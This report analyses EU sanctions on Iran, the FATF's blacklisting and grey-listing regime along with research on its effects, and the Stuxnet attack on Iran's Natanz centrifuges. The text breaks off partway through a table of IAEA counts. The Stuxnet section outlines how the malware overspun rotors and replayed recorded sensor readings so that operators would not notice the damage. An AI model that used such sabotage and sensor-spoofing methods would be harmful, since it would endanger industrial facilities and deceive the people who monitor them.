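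Some of the harm to ordinary Iranians now comes from the rules and not from overcautious banks. In August 2026 the Treasury suspended licences that had allowed certain remittances to Iran, including personal transfers, according to Steptoe's *Treasury launches new broad Iran sanctions initiative and expands secondary sanctions risk*. In September the Treasury said in *Operation Economic Outcast Strikes Iran’s Global Terrorist Proxy Network* that it would presume against granting new licences "except in limited circumstances". An Iranian in Los Angeles who relied on one of the suspended licences to support her parents in Tehran can no longer use it, even though the money has nothing to do with Iran's nuclear programme.

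## European Union sanctions on Iran, 2010 to 2012

By 2010 the United States had hardly any trade with Iran left to restrict. The European Union still imported about €14.5 billion of Iranian goods that year, 90% of them from the oil sector, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. By the end of 2012 EU governments had banned Iranian oil imports and many of the banking, insurance and shipping services that Iran bought from Europe. Most of these sanctions were autonomous, meaning the EU adopted them on its own authority rather than to carry out a Security Council resolution.

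### What resolution 1929 asked for and what Europe added

The Security Council adopted resolution 1929 on 9 June 2010. Eight days later EU leaders asked for measures to carry it out and for "accompanying measures" of their own. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member governments vote, adopted both on 26 July in *Council Decision 2010/413/CFSP* (2010). This council is separate from the UN Security Council. The decision's preamble attributes some measures to the resolution and others to the EU's leaders, so it is fairly easy to tell them apart.

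| Subject | Resolution 1929 | EU decision of July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | Noted a "potential connection" between energy revenue and nuclear funding | Banned new investment and the sale of key equipment |
| Insurance | Called on states to prevent insurance that could contribute to nuclear work | Banned insurance for Iran's government and Iranian companies |
| Air cargo | Called on states to inspect suspicious cargo | Closed EU airports to Iranian cargo-only flights |
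| Trade finance | Asked for vigilance in business with Iranian companies | Banned new medium- and long-term government support for trade |

The UN resolution required insurers to judge whether a particular policy might help Iran's nuclear programme, whereas the EU decision mostly required them to check whether the customer was Iranian. The EU rule was much easier to enforce, but it also covered a lot of trade unrelated to the programme.

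The EU's blacklist also grew. According to Mondaq, about 494 people and organisations were subject to EU asset freezes over Iran's nuclear programme by early 2012, and the UN had designated only 75 of them.

### The oil ban and the price of unanimity

In November 2011 the IAEA reported evidence that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons technology. On 23 January 2012 EU ministers adopted *Council Decision 2012/35/CFSP*, which banned the import, purchase and transport of Iranian crude oil and petroleum products. It also banned insurance and finance for that trade, banned petrochemical imports, and froze the assets of Iran's central bank.

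Sanctions like these need the agreement of every member government, and in 2012 there were 27. Among them, Greece, Italy and Spain bought the most Iranian oil. Greece was in the middle of its debt crisis, and Iran was selling it oil on credit when other suppliers would not.

Several things made agreement possible. The IAEA's report gave the governments a common reason to act, and a crowd had stormed the British embassy in Tehran that November. ECFR, a European foreign-policy think tank, credits Britain, France and Germany with rallying the others, including Sweden, which had misgivings about sanctions. ECFR also lists avoiding a regional war among Europe's aims. Israel was openly discussing an attack on Iran, and governments that disliked sanctions might well have thought an attack would be worse.

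A veto was also less attractive because the United States had recently threatened to penalize banks that paid Iran's central bank for oil. Even if Greece had vetoed the embargo, its refineries would have had trouble paying Iran. In March the United States exempted ten EU members from the penalties because they were cutting their purchases of Iranian oil.

The reluctant members still got concessions. Companies could carry out existing oil contracts until 1 July, and ministers promised to review the ban before 1 May to make sure members could find other oil. Mondaq describes the transition period as a concession to countries that relied on Iranian crude, notably Greece. A separate exemption, with no end date, let European companies accept Iranian oil as repayment of old debts. This suited the Italian company Eni, which Iran was repaying in oil for earlier investments. The freeze on the central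 bank also had exceptions for authorised payments in ordinary trade.

Another exemption protected Shah Deniz, a gas field in Azerbaijan in which an Iranian state company held a stake alongside European firms. EU diplomats lobbied the US Congress to spare it, ECFR reports, and ministers wrote an exemption into the EU's own rules that October. Britain was still making an exception for the project in 2025, when it issued a licence for work to continue.

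### SWIFT

In March 2012 the EU banned companies from providing financial messaging services to Iranian banks it had sanctioned. The ban was aimed at SWIFT, the Belgian messaging cooperative. Swift (2012) announced that it would disconnect those banks on 17 March, after the Belgian Treasury confirmed that the ban applied. SWIFT's chief executive called the disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

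SWIFT also faced pressure from the US Congress, where members wanted to penalise it for serving Iranian banks. European diplomats had lobbied against such penalties. European governments probably preferred to order the disconnection themselves, under their own law, rather than see Congress punish a European company.

The order covered only the Iranian banks on the EU list. Other banks could stay connected, so much more now depended on whether the EU had good grounds for listing a particular bank.

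### How an insurance rule reached Japan

The EU's oil embargo bound European buyers, but its insurance ban also affected buyers in Asia, even though the EU imposed no secondary sanctions. EU rules apply to EU nationals and companies wherever they work, but WilmerHale's *Expanded European Union Sanctions Against Iran* notes that they don't apply to subsidiaries that European companies have incorporated outside the EU. The insurance ban therefore covered oil shipments anywhere in the world if a European insurer was involved, as the law firm HSF Kramer noted at the time.

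Oil shipments by tanker nearly always involved a European insurer. A loaded tanker needs cover against oil spills, which can cost billions of dollars, and many ports will not admit a ship without this cover. Most shipowners get it from mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. Thirteen clubs, most of them European, insured roughly 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They shared large claims among themselves and bought reinsurance together, much of it in London.

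Suppose a Japanese refinery bought Iranian oil and sent a Japanese tanker, insured by the Japanese club, to collect it. No European company was party to the sale, and Japanese law allowed it. But the Japanese club relied on the common pool for large claims, and after 1 July 2012 EU sanctions barred the pool's European members and reinsurers from paying for a spill of Iranian oil. The tanker's owner had to sail without most of the usual cover or not make the voyage.

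Asian governments found ways around this within months. Japan's parliament passed a law in June that let the government guarantee up to $7.6 billion per tanker. South Korea stopped importing Iranian oil in July and resumed in the autumn, with Iran delivering it in its own tankers under its own insurance. China also relied on Iranian tankers. These arrangements limited the trade to what Japan's government would underwrite or Iran's fleet could carry.

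In October, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/635/CFSP* (2012) banned Europeans from building or supplying tankers for Iran and from registering Iranian tankers and cargo ships. It also banned classification services for these ships, the technical inspections that certify a ship as fit to sail, which insurers and ports usually require. Ministers also added Iranian state oil companies to the sanctions list and banned imports of Iranian gas, of which Europe bought very little.

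The same decision barred European banks from dealing with any Iranian bank unless the transaction fell into a permitted category, such as food, medicine, family remittances or lawful trade. Until then, they could generally deal with unlisted Iranian banks if they reported large transfers or got approval for them. Under the new rule, even a payment for medicine needed prior approval if it went through an Iranian bank and exceeded €100,000. An EU regulation in December put most of these measures into detailed rules for companies.

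### How much damage the sanctions did

Iran's crude exports fell by roughly 1.4 million barrels a day between 2011 and 2013, which cost the country more than $50 billion a year at the prices of the time, around $110 a barrel. The EU had been buying about 600,000 barrels a day. Even if Iran found no other buyer for any of that oil, the loss of European customers accounts for only about two-fifths of the fall. Most of the rest came from Asian buyers, who faced both the insurance ban and American pressure to cut their purchases.

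To measure the effect on the whole economy, researchers have to estimate how Iran would have done without sanctions. Gharehgozli (2017) used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble Iran. She weighted 13 countries so that their average matched Iran on seven economic indicators from 1995 to 2010, then compared it with Iran from 2011 to 2014. She concluded that the sanctions had reduced Iran's GDP by as much as 17%.

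Her method attributes the whole gap to sanctions, including any part that came from bad economic policy. It also treats the years before 2011 as free of sanctions, although Iran was already under them. Her last year includes the start of a roughly 60% fall in the oil price, which Bourse & Bazaar's *Who Are the Main Losers When Sanctions Are Imposed* lists among the complications of measuring this period. That fall would have hurt an oil exporter even without sanctions. The 17% is therefore probably better used as an upper estimate than a central one.

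A different approach appears in Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*. They measured how intense the sanctions were in each quarter by counting the daily coverage of them in six leading newspapers, on a scale from 0 to 1. This avoids dividing history into years with sanctions and years without. In simplified form, their equation for growth is

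*g*ₜ = *a* + λ*g*ₜ₋₁ + ψ₀*s*ₜ + ψ₁*s*ₜ₋₁ + controls

Here *g*ₜ is Iran's growth in quarter *t* and *s*ₜ is the sanctions index. The controls include oil prices and growth in the rest of the world, to avoid attributing the effects of a global recession to sanctions. The coefficients ψ₀ and ψ₁ give the effect of sanctions in the same quarter and one quarter later. Growth in one quarter also affects growth in the next, with coefficient λ, so the long-run effect of sanctions is (ψ₀ + ψ₁) / (1 − λ).

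Laudati and Pesaran estimate that without sanctions Iran's economy would have grown by 4–5% a year since 1989, compared with the 3% it achieved. Over 30 years, that difference would have made the economy between a third and three-quarters larger. But the estimate covers three decades of sanctions, mostly American, so it cannot be used to measure the effect of the 2012 bans. Laudati and Pesaran also warn that they cannot separate the effect of sanctions from that of the corruption and bad policy that sanctions encouraged. Their model leaves about 83% of the variation in output growth unexplained.

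Iran also sold its goods elsewhere. Haidar (2017) used Iranian customs records from 2006 to 2011 to track non-oil exports after sanctions closed some markets. Two-thirds of the sanctioned exports went to other countries, as Laudati and Pesaran report, and large exporters suffered less than small ones. His data end before the EU's oil ban, so they don't measure how well Iran coped with the ban. Crude oil is harder to redirect than carpets or pistachios, because few buyers can take it by the tanker-load and insurers and banks can see the shipments. The fall in oil exports after 2011 suggests that redirection worked much less well for oil.

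None of this research isolates the EU's share of the damage. The American threat to banks took full effect on 28 June 2012 and the European embargo three days later, so monthly data cannot separate their effects. The two measures also interacted. European governments gave up Iranian oil partly because the American law was coming, and the Japanese refinery faced American pressure on its bank and a European ban on its insurance for the same cargo.

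The closest test of whether European sanctions were necessary came in 2018, when the United States reimposed its own sanctions over European objections. Iran's oil exports fell even lower than in 2013, so European sanctions were evidently not necessary for a collapse of that size. The test is imperfect because by 2019 the United States had withdrawn the exemptions that let Iran's main customers keep buying smaller amounts in 2012.

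### The listings that failed in court

A company on the EU list can ask the EU's General Court to annul its listing. The EU listed Bank Mellat and Bank Saderat in July 2010 for providing banking services to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Bank Mellat won its case in January 2013, and Bank Saderat won a week later. The court found that some of the EU's reasons were too vague for the banks to answer, and that the EU had not produced evidence for the specific allegations.

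The weakness was partly in how the EU made its list. A member government proposed a name, often based on its own intelligence, and the others agreed without seeing much of the evidence. When the bank sued, the lawyers defending the listing had little to show the judges. In November 2013 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in a case about Fulmen, an Iranian engineering company, that EU governments may keep intelligence secret if they have good reason. They must then justify the listing with whatever evidence is left, and there was none in Fulmen's case.

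Britain imposed its own ban on Bank Mellat in 2009, and its courts allowed the government to present evidence that the bank could not see. The UK Supreme Court held its first closed hearing to consider this evidence and decided that the evidence made no difference. In June 2013 the court quashed the ban because the government had not given a good reason for singling out Mellat from other Iranian banks.

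The national shipping line, IRISL, won its case in September 2013 for a different reason. The EU had good evidence that IRISL had carried Iranian arms in breach of a UN embargo. But it had listed the company for supporting nuclear proliferation, and the arms shipments did not prove that. The judges held that the risk of IRISL carrying nuclear goods was not enough to justify the listing under the EU's own criteria.

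These victories brought the companies limited relief. The annulments did not take effect while the EU appealed, so Bank Mellat stayed on the list until the nuclear deal removed it in January 2016. The Court of Justice dismissed the EU's appeal the following month. The EU changed its listing criteria to cover companies that had themselves broken UN sanctions, then relisted IRISL in November 2013 on the evidence it already had. The courts upheld that listing.

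Bank Tejarat is perhaps the clearest example of how the EU adapted. The EU listed the bank in January 2012, accusing it of helping Iran's atomic energy agency try to buy uranium concentrate, and the General Court annulled the listing in 2015 for lack of evidence. Within three months the EU relisted the bank for financing state oil and gas projects, and this time it won in court. It could use this new basis because the January 2012 decision had added support for the Iranian government as a ground for listing. Such support is easy to prove for a state bank because it appears in public records, while the only evidence of a bank's role in a uranium purchase may be an intercepted message.

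The courts therefore improved the evidence, but they also encouraged the EU to make accusations that were easier to prove and less closely tied to the nuclear programme. They never found that the banks were innocent, and some governments may well have had good intelligence that they could not use. But the EU was freezing assets on allegations that its own lawyers could not support and the banks could not defend themselves against.

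### What brought Iran to the interim deal

On 24 November 2013 Iran agreed to an interim deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5% and get rid of its stock enriched to nearly 20%. In return it would receive sanctions relief, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money in instalments. The EU suspended its ban on insuring oil shipments to Iran's remaining customers.

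Supporters say the sanctions forced Iran to negotiate. Oil exports had halved and the currency had collapsed by June 2013, when Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions lifted. Earlier that year, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) wrote that a negotiated deal would vindicate the European strategy, but a deal alone would not show that the strategy worked, because it could have come about for other reasons.

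Critics point out that Iran kept expanding its programme under the sanctions, from about 9,000 installed centrifuges in 2010 to about 19,000 in late 2013. In their view, the change came from the United States, which in secret talks in Oman dropped its long-standing demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Others give most of the credit to Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator, but the Oman talks began before his election, so he cannot be the whole explanation.

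The accounts are largely compatible. Iran wanted relief so badly because of the sanctions, and it could accept these terms because of the American concession. Laudati and Pesaran cite several studies that found the economic burden of sanctions high but not decisive for political change in Iran, and they link the 2015 agreement to both the breadth of the sanctions and Rouhani's arrival. The sanctions did not achieve the halt to enrichment that the Security Council had demanded, but they probably helped secure limits on it, which Iran had little reason to accept without getting something in return.

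### The return of the measures in 2025

The EU lifted or suspended most of these sanctions in January 2016 under the nuclear deal. In October 2023, when some UN restrictions on Iran were due to expire, the EU moved names from the part of its sanctions list that follows the UN to the part it controls itself, which kept those people and companies under sanctions.

Snapback led the EU to reinstate the remaining sanctions. On 29 September 2025, the Council of the EU adopted *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972* (2025) and related acts, which restored the UN measures in EU law and reimposed the EU's own. Companies had until 1 January 2026 to finish most existing contracts.

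The decision has two lists. Annex I contains the people and companies named by the Security Council or its committee, which the EU must include. Annex II contains the EU's own additions, and ministers can change it only unanimously. According to Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025), the UN names include Bank Sepah, while the EU added Iran's central bank and the National Iranian Oil Company. Bank Mellat and Bank Saderat are also back on the EU's list, twelve years after they won in court.

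The EU's bans on buying Iranian oil, gas and petrochemicals are also autonomous, as are its broad restrictions on energy investment, insurance and shipping. Its restrictions on arms, nuclear goods and missile technology largely carry out the UN resolutions, though the EU's lists of banned goods are longer. Russia's claim that the UN sanctions never returned matters less for the autonomous measures, because the EU can decide for itself what its companies may buy. The EU still cited snapback as the trigger for reimposing them.

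The EU still uses the broad ground for listing it added in 2012. On 30 July 2026 it listed Ali Ansari, an Iranian businessman, for supporting the government by moving oil money abroad and buying property for people connected to Iran's leaders. In his entry in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/1885* (2026), the Council of the EU does not accuse him of buying anything for the nuclear programme.

The restored sanctions have much less trade to stop than those of 2012. The EU imported only €0.8 billion of Iranian goods in 2024 and exported €3.7 billion, according to Steptoe, so a new oil embargo costs Iran almost nothing. The export bans and payment rules matter more. Companies selling medical goods, for example, may again need to report routine payments or get approval for them. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands account for about two-thirds of the remaining trade, Euronews reports. Any one of them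 could veto further measures, and a single government could also block the repeal of the EU's own sanctions, because both decisions require unanimity.

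## The Financial Action Task Force and standards against proliferation financing

American and European sanctions affect banks that need dollars or operate in the EU. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, tries to change the rules that banks follow in every country. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, set it up in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. The FATF later took on terrorist financing and proliferation financing, which means raising or moving money for the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

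FATF has no founding treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding. It has 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. Most other governments belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same standards. Together, FATF and these bodies cover more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2025), so nearly every government has promised to follow rules that about forty members wrote.

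### From a recommendation to a listing

The Task Force's 40 recommendations set out what a country's laws and agencies should do. For example, countries should require banks to find out who really owns a company that opens an account, and to report suspicious payments. Roughly once a decade, experts from other governments and international bodies examine each country in a mutual evaluation. They compare its laws with the recommendations, visit the country and rate how well its system works in practice. The government can contest the draft report before the Task Force's members discuss it.

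FATF can place a country with serious gaps on its grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The country's government commits to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF removes the country from the list after a visit confirms that the plan is complete. Iraq's regional body adopted its evaluation of Iraq in November 2024, and FATF grey-listed the country in June 2026. Iraq's plan calls for more money-laundering investigations, better detection of informal money-transfer businesses and stronger defences against evasion of proliferation sanctions, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*.

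The blacklist is for countries whose gaps are worse and whose governments have not done enough about them. FATF asks all governments to make their banks apply enhanced due diligence to these countries, meaning extra checks on customers and the source of their money. In the worst cases it also calls for countermeasures, such as refusing to let the country's banks open branches abroad or closing their correspondent accounts. Since 2010 only Iran and North Korea have faced countermeasures. Myanmar is also on the blacklist, but FATF asks only for extra checks in its case.

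FATF cannot give orders to a bank, so each government has to turn the call into rules for its own banks. Governments could use the same method in other industries, for instance with a standard for companies that rent out computing power for AI.

### Why banks react before the law changes

*International cooperation* (2026), a summary of FATF decisions by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, explains that FATF does not ask for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries. FATF also says that banks should not cut off whole classes of customers. But it encourages governments to consider its findings when they assess risk, and a bank's supervisor may later ask what the bank did about those findings.

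Consider a London bank that holds a correspondent account for a bank in Baghdad. When FATF grey-lists Iraq, the London bank may raise Iraq's risk score, and its software will then flag more Iraqi payments for staff to check. The bank's choice is the one it faces under American sanctions, with the cost of the checks, *c*, added. It keeps the account if

*π* > *c* + *p* × *L*

where *π* is its income from the account and *p* × *L* is again the loss it can expect from penalties. If the account earns $100,000 a year and the checks cost $40,000, it is probably worth keeping. If grey-listing raises the cost of the checks to $120,000, the account loses money even if the bank has no fear of a penalty. (These numbers are invented.) Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, add that banks also worry that a grey-listed country will move to the blacklist.

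The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that banks and investors restrict a listed country's access to capital, which gives its government a reason to comply. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), according to a summary by the bookseller Woodslane, she adds that banks in the listed country lose foreign business, so they lobby their own government for the laws that FATF wants. The pressure therefore comes largely from foreign banks cutting business with the country, although FATF officially tells them not to do this wholesale.

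### What FATF asks on proliferation

FATF added proliferation financing to its recommendations in 2012. Under Recommendation 7, every country should freeze, without delay, the funds of anyone the Security Council has designated in connection with weapons of mass destruction, and stop others from giving them money. Ideally the freeze takes effect within hours, because a company that learns of its designation can empty an account in an afternoon. The Council's resolutions already required UN members to do this, but under Recommendation 7 outside assessors check whether they do.

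The Hong Kong front company that buys vacuum pumps would pass a check against the UN list because its name isn't there. In October 2020 FATF required governments and banks to assess proliferation-financing risk. They must now work out how somebody might evade the UN asset freeze, for example by using a new company to act for a listed one, and take steps to prevent it. The Hong Kong bank therefore has more reason to ask who owns its customer. But FATF defined the risk as the breach, neglect or evasion of the UN sanctions that Recommendation 7 covers. A buyer who works for a weapons programme but has no link to a UN-listed party falls outside the definition.

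Because the standard depends on the Council, it changes whenever the UN sanctions do. When the UN asset freezes on Iran expired in October 2023, Recommendation 7 no longer required countries to apply them. FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran*, published on 29 October 2025, announced that the six old resolutions applied again and that assessors would check how countries carried them out.

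Russia and China deny that those resolutions returned. China is a FATF member, but a Chinese bank that ignores the restored list is following its own government's view of the law. FATF can give China a poor rating at its next evaluation, but that is unlikely to worry a country of its size much. The Council's committee has also been unable to agree on updates to the list, while procurement networks keep changing companies. A government that accepts the list could therefore carry out Recommendation 7 perfectly and still freeze little of the money those networks use today.

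Disputes in the Council also leave assessors with less information. FATF says in its June 2026 blacklist statement, *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*, that the end of the UN panel on North Korea has made it harder to get reliable information on the risk.

### Iran on the blacklist

FATF called for countermeasures against Iran in February 2009. It suspended them in June 2016, five months after the nuclear deal took effect, because Iran had promised to carry out an action plan. Iran stayed on the blacklist in the meantime. The plan's deadline passed in January 2018 with much of the work undone, but FATF kept extending the suspension. In October 2019 it called for closer supervision of Iranian banks' foreign branches, and in February 2020 it brought back full countermeasures.

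Much of the argument since then has been about two UN treaties, the Palermo Convention on organised crime and the Terrorist Financing Convention. Iran's parliament voted to join the Terrorist Financing Convention in 2018, but the bill stalled for years because hardliners feared it would restrict support for armed groups allied with Iran, according to TRT World's *FATF deadlock shows Iran caught between ‘resistance axis’ and economic peril*. The newspaper Kayhan warned that joining such arrangements would hand the country's banking information to its enemies. President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran could not get sanctions lifted without settling the FATF question, according to Radio Farda's *افاِیتیاف*.

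A council that arbitrates disputes over Iranian laws approved the Palermo Convention in May 2025 and the Terrorist Financing Convention in early October, days after snapback. It attached conditions, mainly so that Iran could keep its own definition of terrorism. FATF judged the conditions on the Palermo Convention "overly broad" in its October statement, *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025), and reached the same view of those on the Terrorist Financing Convention in February 2026. Iran's foreign ministry blamed American pressure.

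In October 2025, the Financial Action Task Force named two countermeasures against Iran, both concerning bank branches and offices. In its June 2026 statement, it also asked governments to limit transactions with Iran according to risk, prohibit new correspondent accounts and review existing ones, and it extended the measures to companies that handle cryptocurrency. It was more cautious about humanitarian payments to Iran than to Myanmar. Governments should ensure that payments to Myanmar are "neither disrupted nor discouraged", but should handle payments for food, medicine and family support in Iran "on a risk basis". That wording gives banks that already refuse such payments out of caution little reason to accept them.

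Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *"فاتف": تقدم محدود في ملف إيران مع إبقائها على القائمة السوداء* reports that 11 of 39 FATF members supported Iran at the February meeting and the other 28 approved the tougher measures. The figures seem to come from the Iranian side, and FATF, which does not publish vote counts, has not confirmed them. In October 2026 FATF gave Iran credit for a new framework for handling foreign requests to freeze assets, but left it on the list because its laws still did not properly criminalise terrorist financing or provide for the required sanctions.

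None of the six tasks that FATF set out for Iran in June 2026 directly concerns its nuclear programme. They cover areas such as terrorist financing, customer checks and unlicensed money-transfer businesses. Iran could complete all six and keep all its centrifuges, and it would still have to complete them if it stopped enriching uranium. Some of the tasks would help with nonproliferation, since front companies are easier to trace when banks verify their customers and record who is sending a payment. But FATF's main demand, that Iran stop exempting groups it regards as resistance movements, concerns groups such as Hezbollah more than the nuclear programme.

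### North Korea

FATF has urged all countries since 2011 to apply countermeasures against North Korea. It now asks them to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close those banks' branches and limit business with North Koreans. FATF's statement includes no action plan for North Korea comparable to Iran's. In February 2024, FATF noted that North Korea had nevertheless become better connected to the international financial system.

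FATF's 2025 report on sanctions evasion names North Korea as the most significant actor in proliferation financing and links it to a $1.5 billion cryptocurrency theft, according to Business Today's *FATF calls for global crackdown on weapons funding via crypto fake firms* (2025). Market pressure works through a government's wish for loans and foreign business. Iran's president says he wants the banking restrictions lifted, but domestic opponents dispute what Iran should concede in return. North Korea can steal money without gaining a foreign bank's trust, though it still needs help to turn the proceeds into goods.

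### What grey-listing costs a country

If market enforcement works, grey-listing should reduce the money coming into a country. Morse estimated that grey-listing cut flows into banks by around 15–16%, using data from 2010 to 2015 on 39 countries, ten of them grey-listed.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, looked at all kinds of capital. Their main sample covers 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, from 2000 to 2017. FATF grey-listed 28 of them. In simplified form, they estimated

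*y*ᵢₜ = α*d*ᵢₜ + β*x*ᵢₜ + μᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the capital flowing into country *i* in quarter *t*, as a percentage of GDP, and *d*ᵢₜ is 1 around the time of grey-listing and 0 otherwise, so α is the effect of grey-listing on capital inflows. The term μᵢ allows for lasting differences between countries, *x*ᵢₜ stands for other factors that might matter, such as interest rates, credit ratings and commodity prices, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder.

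Including variations and combinations, *x* contained 2,842 variables, too many for an ordinary regression. Kida and Paetzold narrowed them down using lasso, which penalises large coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. They ran it once to find the variables that best predict capital inflows and again to find those that best predict grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression with *d* and every variable selected in either run. Without the second run, a variable that strongly predicts grey-listing but only weakly predicts inflows could be dropped, and the regression would then attribute its effect to the listing.

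They found that inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows each fell by about 3% of GDP. The figures compare quarterly flows with quarterly GDP, so a fall that lasted one quarter would equal about 1.9% of a year's GDP. Inflows recovered quickly after the first drop.

The estimate falls from 7.6% to 4.8% when the window narrows from three quarters on either side of the announcement to one. The wider window may include losses that came early because investors expected the listing, or late because they reacted slowly. It may also include losses with another cause, such as a banking scandal that both frightened investors and drew FATF's attention. Lasso can't correct for such a scandal if it is missing from the data.

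Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from earlier adjustments. They estimated that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Comparing flows just before and just after publication, they found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. After leaving the list, countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen closed accounts.

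However, a reanalysis of cross-border bank lending with more complete listing data found no significant link between listing and lending, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. One explanation is that banks can buy detailed risk reports on individual customers, which are more informative than a list of countries. The smaller estimates from 2026 seem the best guide to the effect of listing itself, and 7.6% looks too high. But a finance minister who expects investors to leave will push for new laws whether or not they would have left, so FATF can get laws changed even if the financial harm is small.

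### New laws and stopped payments

FATF (2025) reported in June that only 16% of the countries assessed had shown high or substantial effectiveness in applying UN proliferation sanctions. Nearly all the assessed countries had promised to apply these sanctions, and many had passed the necessary laws. The rating covers a country's system and does not count the payments its banks have blocked, so even the countries in the 16% may have blocked few.

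The United Arab Emirates left the grey list in February 2024 after completing its action plan. FinCEN's latest figures on suspected Iranian shadow banking begin almost a year later and still show large sums flowing into the Emirates. Iran's front companies evidently still found banks there, although the country may well have better laws and more investigators than before it was listed. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise note that their results measure how banks respond to a listing, not whether money laundering falls.

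### Who decides which countries to list

Most countries that FATF can list have no vote in it. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows after listing was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024), in *Do Things Fall Apart?*, argue that scholars have paid too little attention to politics and bias in the listings. Lin (2019), in *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, criticises FATF members' political manoeuvring over its decisions.

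Some critics think FATF is too lenient with well-connected countries. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner (2024) complained that FATF had taken Turkey off the grey list without explaining how it had weighed the country's support for Hamas.

Defenders answer that FATF applies the same procedure to its own members and to America's friends. Turkey and South Africa, both members, have spent time on the grey list. A review of Morse's book in Lawfare describes the process as technocratic, which suggests that Washington does not simply pick the names. The United States is evaluated too. FATF approved the latest US evaluation in October 2026, for publication in December, according to ABC Color's *Mónaco, Bulgaria, Costa de Marfil y RD del Congo salen* (2026).

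This is a fair reply to the charge of American control but a weaker one to the complaint about representation. A government on the grey list can show that it has met the standard, but it cannot vote to change the standard unless it is a member. FATF has made some concessions: it invites non-members to take part in its meetings as guests, and in October 2026 it agreed to tailor its assessments for countries with few resources, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*. Tailored assessments should let a small finance ministry deal first with the gaps that matter most.

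## Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

Sanctions and banking rules make it harder for Iran to buy parts for new centrifuges, but they do not stop the ones already running. Around 2007 the United States and Israel reportedly began trying to break those machines with a computer program now known as Stuxnet. It probably destroyed centrifuges, but experts still disagree about whether it delayed Iran by years or hardly at all.

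### Why centrifuges break

A gas centrifuge spins a tall, thin-walled tube, called a rotor, in a near vacuum. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride, a uranium compound that is a gas at low pressure. The spinning pushes the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall and leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235, which reactors and bombs need. Because one machine enriches the gas only slightly, Iran linked the centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, in cascades of 164, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next.

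A faster rotor separates much more uranium, so designers run it close to the limit of what the metal can withstand. Iran's IR-1 is a version of the Pakistani centrifuge that Khan sold to Iran. Its rotor wall is designed to move at 334 metres per second, about the speed of sound, and the aluminium tube breaks apart at around 440 to 450 metres per second. Iran often ran its machines slightly below the design speed to protect them, but still lost up to a tenth of them in a normal year.

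Slowing a centrifuge down is also dangerous because the rotor vibrates violently at certain lower speeds, so operators have to slow it in a controlled way. If the pressure inside rises too far, some of the gas can turn solid and unbalance the rotor.

### What the code did at Natanz

Stuxnet took over the small industrial computers that controlled the valves and motors at Natanz. An early version was active by late 2007, when Iran was setting up its first large group of cascades. It secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a group, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The institute, a Washington think tank that follows nuclear programmes, thinks the attackers could have damaged many centrifuges this way without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

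A later version drove the rotors far too fast for a short time, let them run normally for about a month, and then slowed them down. Meanwhile it disabled the alarms and deceived the operators. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Schneier's *More Stuxnet News*, the program recorded the plant's readings during normal operation and played them back while the centrifuges were spinning out of control. Since IR-1s often broke anyway, an engineer who found a wrecked one had good reason to blame a bad part.

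The control computers had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the code inside. Journalist Kim Zetter writes in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that a Dutch mole installed the code in the autumn of 2007. She reports that the developers tested it in the United States in early 2006 and that President Bush approved the operation after seeing the results. The New York Times reported that Israel had tested it on nearly identical centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear site.

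Neither government has acknowledged building Stuxnet. The reports of a joint operation rest mostly on unnamed officials, but there are many of them and they broadly agree.

### Counting the broken machines

IAEA inspectors were not looking for malicious software, but they did count centrifuges. Their quarterly reports show trouble in one group of 18 cascades, known as module A26. The figures below come from Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

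| IAEA count | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum but not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | At most 1 | 11 |

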